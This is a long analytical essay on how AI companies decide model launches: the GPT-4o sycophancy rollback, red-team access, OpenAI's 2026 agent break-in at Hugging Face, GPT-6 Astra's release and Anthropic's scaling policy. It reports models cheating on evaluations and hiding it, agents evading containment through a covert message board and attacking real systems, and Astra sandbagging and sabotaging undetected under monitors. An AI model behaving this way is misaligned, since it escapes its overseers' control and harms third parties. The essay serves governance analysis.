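The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then judged the updated model by the same kind of ratings, which a sycophantic model would earn at least as easily as a good one.

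An invented example shows how even a vague complaint from expert testers can be better evidence of sycophancy than an A/B test. Suppose that before testing there was a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the update was badly sycophantic, and that the A/B test would look good nine times out of ten whether it was or not. A good result then leaves the chance at 10%, however many users took part. Now suppose expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates but only 15% of sound ones. Their unease multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.15 = 4, making them 4 to 9, and the chance of sycophancy rises to about 31%.

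Preferring the numbers was still an understandable mistake. A few experts who know the old model well may dislike any change in its tone, and "slightly off" gives an engineer nothing to fix. The product is also meant for ordinary users. Hardly anyone would have criticised OpenAI for overruling its testers if the update had succeeded, and judging the decision by its outcome is the kind of hindsight Allspaw warned about in the Knight case. But the old version worked and OpenAI mentions no deadline, so it could have delayed the launch for a few days to find out what the testers were noticing.

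### What OpenAI changed, and whether it lasted

OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence against the model was qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

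These changes created a formal way, missing in April, to stop a launch over a tester's doubts. OpenAI did not say who would weigh those doubts or whether the tester would get an answer.

Concern about sycophancy outlasted the rollback. In July 2025 Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compared OpenAI's statements with its actions, after the journalist Kashmir Hill had reported that a chatbot's answers sent people "spiraling". The more telling evidence on the launch process concerns a different fault, cheating. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software (METR, 2026). In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. From these tests and from incidents that OpenAI disclosed, METR concluded that the model had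 overt bad tendencies, including concealing its misbehaviour.

OpenAI's 2025 list of possible grounds for blocking a launch included deception, yet the company released GPT-5.6 Sol. That does not prove it broke its promise, because it had promised to consider such problems and may have judged these tolerable. METR was somewhat reassured because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the incidents and the company had passed them on. Testers' findings seem to be reaching more people than in April 2025, but it is harder to tell whether they have more influence on the people who decide. The case also provides little evidence about whether newer models flatter their users.

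### Whom a red team should report to

Armed forces worried about this long before AI companies did. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, reviewed the Pentagon's red teams. It used the term broadly, to cover devil's advocates, independent advisers and people who play the enemy. The chairman called the teams' record "mixed at best", and the task force thought the main difficulty was balancing independence against interaction. A team that stays too far from the people it is testing becomes what the board called "just another sideline critic", while one that works too closely with them starts to guess what they want to hear.

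A red team that reports to the *product team* has the best access. It sees unfinished versions, can ask the engineers what changed, and may get a fault fixed the same afternoon. But its findings go first to the people whose launch they would delay, and those people can soften the findings before anyone else hears them. The board observed that an engineer has trouble challenging a chief engineer he has worked for and will work for again. The GPT-4o testers were model designers, though OpenAI does not say who they reported to.

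In a *separate safety organisation*, the team's pay and promotion need not depend on the launch. The team still works inside the company and can see confidential data, but it hears about changes later and has to ask the product team for time and working copies of the model. It may also lack the power to act on its findings. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can only make recommendations. A US Navy programme, the board's best example of a lasting red team, solved this problem. Since the early 1970s, it had looked for ways an enemy might find or threaten the country's missile submarines. It had stable funding and detailed access to the submarine programme, and it answered to a senior official outside that programme's management who could order corrections.

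Reporting straight to the final decision-maker removes the people in between who might soften a finding. But that person usually wants the launch too, has little time, and can ignore bad news without anyone else knowing. In May 1942 the Japanese navy held war games to test its plan for attacking Midway. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, overruled the umpires when they ruled against the Japanese side. Someone asked how the carrier force would respond if American carriers appeared on its flank, and the answer was vague. Nobody prepared for this, and American carriers did appear there in the battle. Many officers had left the games unhappy with the plan but had not said so.

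A reporting line to the *board of directors* protects the team from the chief executive. But directors meet infrequently, usually know less about the technology, and rely on executives to prepare the information they see. TSB's directors received 972 pages for one meeting. The Defense Science Board suggested a chief executive, cabinet secretary or board as sponsor when the whole enterprise's future was at stake, and an operating executive or programme manager for ordinary projects. By that standard, directors should hear about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but could reasonably leave ChatGPT's tone to others.

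An *outside body* has no careers to protect inside the company and may be able to publish its findings. The Defense Science Board thought that a 1998 commission created by Congress was perhaps the outside review with the greatest effect on American missile defence. Evaluators of AI models seldom have such backing, so companies largely decide what evaluators may see, for how long, and what they may reveal. Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could simply verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An outsider therefore has to exercise much the same judgement as an insider, usually with less information.

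A company can do both. Testers can work beside the product team every day, as long as their findings also go, unedited, to someone who is not responsible for the launch date.

### How much time and access testers get

Less than two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, but now sometimes had less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless" and thought the company should be growing more cautious. A former employee also criticised testing "checkpoints", intermediate versions that engineers are still changing.

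OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. Automation is a fair answer for tests made up of thousands of set questions, but a poor one for noticing problems nobody thought to ask about. In the GPT-4o case, the automated tests looked fine while human testers had doubts. The claim about checkpoints is easier to verify, because a company can rerun a sample of the tests on the final version.

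For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version with its safeguards removed, and the model's unedited written reasoning. METR still could not reliably measure the model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. A signatory who saw only one of these numbers would not know how much it depended on how METR counted cheating. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

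OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of this review, but warned that the exercise "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information.

In September 2026 METR had ten business days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research. METR (2026) notes that it did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions METR as one of the external evaluators that tested the model before release, so someone who read only the announcement might think METR had examined more than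 it did.

Access has since improved in some respects. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. However, Anthropic later redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Permission is a bigger problem than money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it free use of their models. METR has also tested some models, such as DeepSeek's, without the developer's involvement, but only after their release.

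Government testers depend on goodwill too. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many models before release but has no legal power to demand them. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to ensure American systems were secure first. The administration reversed the request in October, after an interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put at 17 days. That is longer than METR had with Opus 5.5, so a pause this long could cover the whole period in which an outsider would normally test a model.

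The institute acknowledges limits beyond access. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier systems. Risks now arise while companies are still developing a model, and a test just before release comes too late for those. Testing can also be dangerous. During one of the institute's cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most evaluation around the start of October. A company that had counted on those results for a September launch would have had to delay the launch or go ahead without them.

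### Findings that someone has to answer

Testers with good access and a well-chosen reporting line achieve little if nobody has to respond to their findings. In the 1990s the Pentagon's missile defence organisation set up a programme in which small groups of young officers and civilians, without classified information, tried to defeat American defences. They designed countermeasures, often building them from commercial parts, and several worked in flight tests. Yet the Defense Science Board could not tell whether the programme had much impact on missile defence.

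OpenAI considered the GPT-4o testers' doubts before launching, but it treated them as a reason not to launch and decided that the favorable metrics outweighed them. If every serious finding had required a written answer, somebody would have had to investigate the doubts.

The person who answers a tester's finding should have authority over the launch and should not be the one whose work it criticises. The answer must come early enough before the go/no-go decision to leave time for another test, and the launch should wait for it. The answer could report a fix, describe a further test that settled the matter, or accept the risk and explain why, over a named person's signature. The tester should see the answer and be able to appeal once to someone more senior. Waymo's Escalated Issues, which have a deadline and a reviewer, work partly this way.

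Whoever had to answer for the April update would have started by asking the testers for examples. The testers could then have written fifty conversations in which a user was furious with a relative or excited about a reckless plan, and compared the old and new models' replies. This might have taken two or three days. It might not have exposed the problem, but the testers would have been looking at roughly the behaviour that users noticed over the first weekend. If OpenAI had still launched the update, it would have had a record of who accepted the risk and what they knew.

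### The case against giving every tester a veto

If any tester could stop a release, as some people want, false alarms would block many sound ones. If 20 testers each object wrongly to 5% of sound releases, and do so independently, at least one of them will block 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of those releases. Real testers' mistakes overlap, which lowers the figure, but a company with many testers would still lose a lot of good work. Users would wait longer for better answers and security fixes. The Defense Science Board also warned that heavy-handed criticism at an early stage can kill promising ideas. It wanted leaders to consider a red team's findings seriously, but said this "does not imply acceptance".

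A veto could also discourage testers from speaking up. If they know that a remark will halt a launch, and that two hundred colleagues will want to know why, they may not mention a faint doubt like the useful one testers raised in April 2025.

The objection applies much less to a required answer, which delays a release but doesn't let the tester forbid it. When a product already works, delaying an update by a few days does little harm. An urgent security fix might justify releasing first and answering within a day, if engineers can withdraw the change quickly. The power to block a release makes more sense for a small number of people and for harms that a rollback cannot undo. For example, if a company publishes a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone could copy them.

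Required answers can become a formality, with a busy manager writing "risk accepted" forty times in an afternoon. To check for this, a company could record every doubt that managers overruled and count, six months later, how many were right. The count would also replace the invented figures of 60% and 15% with real ones, so anyone comparing a tester's unease with a good A/B result would know roughly how much weight to give the unease.

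## OpenAI in 2026: an advisory group, a chief executive and a board committee

OpenAI's strictest rules for releasing models deal with much worse harms than flattery. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised nine days before the GPT-4o update, concerns "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Two decisions in the summer of 2026 tested how the company handles such risks. Staff had to decide whether to stop internal tests in which AI agents were getting around their restrictions. OpenAI then had to decide whether to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for its ability to attack computer systems.

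### Two reports and a recommendation

The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement (how far a model can speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

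Before a release, staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper work first, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies by outsiders. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists how the harm could occur, the safeguards against each route, how well they work, the remaining risk and any notable limits of the evidence. This report is close to a safety case, and asking its writers to point out weaknesses is a modest defence against confirmation bias. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower conditions for release.

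The group is advisory. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes every go/no-go decision and accepts the residual risk. The same person, whom the framework defines as OpenAI's leadership, also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation, since the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

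Parts of this arrangement make sense, because it is clear who has to answer for a decision, and advisers cannot block an urgent fix by failing to meet. But the framework already has a fast track for urgent cases, and it lets leadership decide without advice even when nothing is urgent. An executive who expected an unwelcome recommendation could act before it arrived. The group's members are also in an awkward position, because the person they may have to contradict decides whether they keep their seats. A rule could require leadership to explain itself in writing to the board whenever it decides without the group or against its advice. This would take little effort and would not slow anything down.

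OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. The residual risk a signatory may accept therefore depends partly on what other companies do.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet state and European law. It covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. Its section on responsibility makes companies, rather than people, responsible for compliance. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU, with its board overseeing the risks for European purposes. The framework refers to the Preparedness Framework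 for how OpenAI approves deployments, so the chief executive still decides. It also usefully requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would stop holding. Later staff can use this record to tell when they should reopen an approval.

### The committee above the chief executive

Under the Preparedness Framework, the board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. The committee became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that thinks the restructuring was a major loss for the public,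 has been tracking those concessions. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require safety measures, including halting a release. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked for more data before its final review many other times, and that waiting for an answer had delayed the model. He did not recall any pushback.

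This is the best public evidence that somebody above OpenAI's chief executive does more than receive briefings. TSB's directors, by contrast, did not wait for the data before giving up their fallback. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows when the two delays happened or why. It is also unclear how long they lasted. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything they strongly opposed.

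### Who noticed the agents, and who was told

Between May and July 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing unreleased models, its agents got around controls meant to keep them apart and offline. They eventually broke into OpenAI and Hugging Face systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the fullest short account of what staff knew at each stage.

On 12 May the agents began leaving one another messages on an improvised message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using it, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI does not identify the team in its post or say whom, if anyone, the team told.

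On Saturday 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's longer technical report, on-call staff determined that the evaluation did not need to stop. Not For Private Gain describes the same people as *advising* that stopping "was not required". If they were only advising, somebody else presumably had the authority to decide, and neither account identifies that person.

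On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal software service, and the next day staff opened a security incident. The security team blocked a route the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the service, which unintentionally wiped the message board. The leaders handling the incident did not know the board existed or why it mattered, although another team had seen it about six weeks earlier. Not For Private Gain dates the restart of the cyber tests to 7 July. By 8 July the agents had made a new board and were back on the internet, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face.

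Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On the 19th, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network led OpenAI staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests. On the 20th, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, they worked out that the intruders were OpenAI's agents, and they announced this on the 21st. The announcement said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion into its systems.

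### Why nobody stopped the tests

In late May, the reporting line failed to get one team's crucial observation to the people who later needed it. Apparently neither group knew to look for the other, much like the two engineers at the imaginary bank whose fraud filter and ledger were about to clash. With the GPT-4o update, the testers' doubts at least reached the people deciding on the launch.

By 27 June the information had reached staff who could act on it, or at least recommend action, and they judged it unimportant. To decide whether this was careless, we would need answers to the kind of questions Allspaw asked about Knight Capital, such as how often such alerts arrived, what earlier ones had turned out to mean, how much work a halt would have thrown away, and whose permission it needed. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* does not answer them. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI offers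 straight laced postmortem*, complains that the technical report also contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, carried out an outside investigation, but they studied the models' behaviour. One OpenAI employee, quoted in press coverage cited by Not For Private Gain, said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This is only one remark, but if it is typical, staff may have become used to agents misbehaving, as the RAF became used to fuel leaks in its Nimrods.

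OpenAI accepts some of the blame. The company wrote in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It wrote in a blog post the same day that they *should* have. The second wording is fairer, because agents that are online when they are supposed to be offline have defeated a control, and staff could have recognised that in May without knowing that Hugging Face would be the victim.

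Stopping the tests on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. Staff interrupted them after the crash in July, but the problem came back within about a day of the restart. The people in charge thought they were repairing a damaged service and did not realise they also had to contain the agents that had damaged it. Resuming the tests was in effect a go/no-go decision, and OpenAI did not say in its post who made it.

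The Preparedness Framework offered little guidance here. Most of its rules apply when OpenAI deploys a model. For a model rated High in cyber, it also calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but it is debatable whether testing a research model that OpenAI never meant to release counts as large-scale internal use. The framework requires staff to be on call around the clock to deal with security incidents, but it does not specify when they must halt a test. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need, so the evidence for future release decisions came from tests that had no clear sign-off.

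It is also unclear how far up OpenAI the earlier failures to contain the agents were reported before the break-in. In July OpenAI said that it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee on its new controls, and that it would discuss the incident with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group once its review was complete. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures. If it had not, it could not have used its power to order a halt in response to them in June.

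### A default in favour of stopping

OpenAI says it has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the most concrete change. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

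The new rule reverses the default. On 27 June, staff confirmed that something odd was happening but carried on because they saw no need to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause because the alarm was genuine, even though nobody yet understood what the agents were doing.

The rule's weakness is that it applies only to the most severe alerts. Staff misjudged the severity in June, and an automated monitor could do the same with an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which were not running on these tests, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at detecting this sort of behaviour. An alert had also reached people two weeks before the breach, so what they are obliged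 to do after an alert seems to matter more than receiving one sooner.

The 30-minute rule would not have helped the team in late May either, because nobody paged them and they may have thought they had found a curiosity. They needed a rule that applied whether or not anyone was worried, like the one TSB's staff overlooked when they tested only one data centre. OpenAI could require anyone who finds an agent online when it should be offline to report it to a named person the same day, whatever they think it means.

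### Four weeks from the warning to the release

Right after the incident, OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted them one by one under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to deploy.

Astra had no part in the incident. But it did so well at cyberattacks in tests in early August that, on the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, along with a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, much of that work was still on hold, as was the company's largest planned training run.

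OpenAI gave inconsistent reasons for its new safeguards. On 18 August it told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's capabilities. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and the measures also delayed its research. The framework evidently had some influence inside the company, since a Critical rating without such consequences would be much weaker evidence that anyone took it seriously.

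On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, which means that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the same post, OpenAI declared the safeguards good enough for release. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days".

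### The published case for releasing Astra

OpenAI's argument had to address both malicious users and the damage the model might do unprompted. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, added automated filters, applied stricter limits to accounts that looked risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

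That is a large improvement, but about one prompt in twelve still worked. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%, chance of succeeding at least once. The figure for a real attacker should be much lower, because the prompts were unusually hard and the test left out the other layers of protection. The calculation mainly shows how much the approval depended on the filters and on limiting access, and *Path to Astra* gives no comparable number for either.

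To test the model's own conduct, OpenAI built an evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the original evaluation, some perhaps impossible, and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The post does not give the number of tests, so it is hard to tell how rare such cheating would be in use. Even if Astra had never cheated in 300 independent tests, its true rate could still be 1%, and a widely used model gets far more than 300 opportunities. Astra was still flagged for serious misbehaviour in a separate simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, though it received about half as many flags as Sol.

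OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions as customers use it, and can stop a task automatically. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI responds that the test conditions were artificial and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. The company says it regards alignment (training a model to behave as intended) as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer.

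The answer is reasonable but incomplete. If the monitors are weaker, more depends on the evidence that Astra is well behaved, and that evidence comes from tests which a capable model may recognise as tests. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the relevant part of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main technical report on the model, to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Whoever approved the release needed to understand that beforehand. Astra's ability to underperform unnoticed matters little for its cyber rating, which is already the highest. It would matter more in biology or AI research, where a deceptively low score could keep a model below the threshold that triggers safeguards.

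### An approval by "we"

Under the framework, Altman or someone he designated must have approved the release. In *Path to Astra*, the company writes that "we believe" the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is almost the same wording the framework uses for the judgement the Safety Advisory Group has to make. But neither that post nor the *Safety overview* mentions the group's recommendation, who accepted the risk, or any review by the Safety and Security Committee.

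OpenAI did not break a promise by omitting the advisory group's position on Astra. Its framework commits it to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, and it published a good deal, including findings that weakened its case. The framework also commits it to documenting the group's reasoning internally, and employees may ask for a summary of the recommendation. The public, however, cannot tell whether leadership even consulted the group. If Astra does serious damage, it will matter a great deal whether the group recommended the release, opposed it or never gave an opinion. OpenAI could disclose this for each release in two sentences without revealing anything useful to a competitor or an attacker.

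### Writing the standard after seeing the model

The 2025 framework contained no standard for Critical safeguards. It required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified one, and the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It then rated Astra Critical without having made that update. Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need" instead of following standards set in advance. The coalition credits OpenAI for pausing work and for promising, on 18 August, to revise the framework, but thinks the revision should have come before the serious incident that prompted it.

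OpenAI could reply that it did specify the safeguards, in its posts of August and September, and that it had not devised all of them that month. It had been strengthening its cyber protections with each launch since February, when it first deployed a model it treated as High. It is also hard to write good requirements for abilities that no model has yet, and a standard written in April 2025 might have been useless by the time Astra arrived.

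The coalition's complaint about the missing standard is stronger than its complaint about the safeguards. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, but the people who decided in August what would be enough for Astra already knew a lot about the model and worked for a company that wanted to release it. They may have set a demanding standard, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they chose it before or after they knew that Astra would meet it. Even then, OpenAI could have reduced the problem by having the Safety and Security Committee approve written requirements before the safeguard test results came in.

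That assumes the committee has the time and expertise. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give out grants, and in September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Of the nonprofit's ten directors, only Kolter does not also sit on the corporation's board. The agreements with the attorneys general required a second such director by late October, but OpenAI had not named one when the coalition wrote in September.

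The coalition's argument rests partly on a lack of public information. The contract under which the corporation supports the nonprofit is not public, and the committee may have help that nobody has announced. If it doesn't, it has to judge the executives' decisions mainly from what the executives send it, as TSB's directors did. Kolter's account suggests that the committee notices when the material on a model is incomplete and is willing to wait for the rest, but it cannot ask about something it doesn't know exists, such as a message board that nobody has mentioned.

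## Anthropic: risk reports and the people who review them

OpenAI leaves the decision to release a model to its chief executive, but Anthropic requires approval from both its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework now centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The reports assess the danger from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it.

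Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, specialists draft each report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two signatories read the report and the criticism, decide whether the assessment is adequate, and settle any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They then share all of this with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors.

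The board and the trust have to approve a report only if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision, meaning that Anthropic defends a risk partly on the grounds that other companies' AI poses similar risks anyway. Requiring more signatures here makes sense, because that argument could be used to excuse almost anything. But whether the requirement applies depends on how the signatories describe the risk. They can decide on their own if they call it low, but they need approval if they call it high and no worse than the risk from competitors' AI.

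The 2025 version gave the decision to the same two people, who had to inform the board and the trust before a deployment went ahead. They now do so "promptly" after approving a report. In return, the trust has been able since April 2026 to demand an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs the trust's consent to choose the reviewers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not ask for a review of the August 2026 report, and thinks it should at least do so next time.

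The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports that someone has broken it. Staff can report anonymously and can choose another recipient. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one board member must receive it.

### Claude Opus 4 and the danger nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than any of its earlier models had. These included filters meant to keep the model from helping people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and security measures to make it harder to steal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before the release. The tests had not shown that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3, but Anthropic could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models, so it applied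 the protections as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, kept the older protections.

The question was whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. Nobody can test that directly, because it would mean letting people try to make one. Testers instead use exams and exercises on harmless parts of the problem. A model can do well enough on these to cause concern without proving that it could significantly help someone make the weapon.

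Since 2024, Anthropic's policy had required it to apply stricter safeguards unless it could make a positive case that a model was well short of a dangerous threshold. If a company instead adds safeguards only once its tests prove a danger, it will release a model with ambiguous results unprotected.

Shifting the burden of proof in this way makes a decision possible because the signatory no longer needs to know how likely the danger is. Suppose the safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent $100 million of expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. Experts may disagree about whether that chance is 5% or 50%, but the decision is the same either way.

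The shift also has drawbacks. Filters sometimes block legitimate biologists, and running them takes computing power. It gives the company less reason to find out whether the danger is real, and without an answer it is hard to say when anyone could safely remove the protections.

A precaution also has to be switched on everywhere the model is used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers Anthropic's disclosure, in the August 2026 report, that its biological-weapons filters had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vetting made this less dangerous than leaving the filters off for the public. But anyone who approved Opus 4 believing that the filters protected it was wrong about this group for eleven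 months.

Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the release, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to get one by tricking the model into ignoring its restrictions than by theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing raises the same doubt as OpenAI's late standard for Astra.

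Anthropic could make the shift in May 2025 because the stricter safeguards were ready. The same rule requires a company to stop if it cannot rule out a danger and lacks adequate safeguards against it.

### The promise to pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had been committed since the first version of its policy in 2023 to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, made that commitment conditional on what competitors do.

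Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite reinforced what had worked and made its decisions more transparent and accountable.

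The policy still requires a delay in two situations, both involving models that can dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

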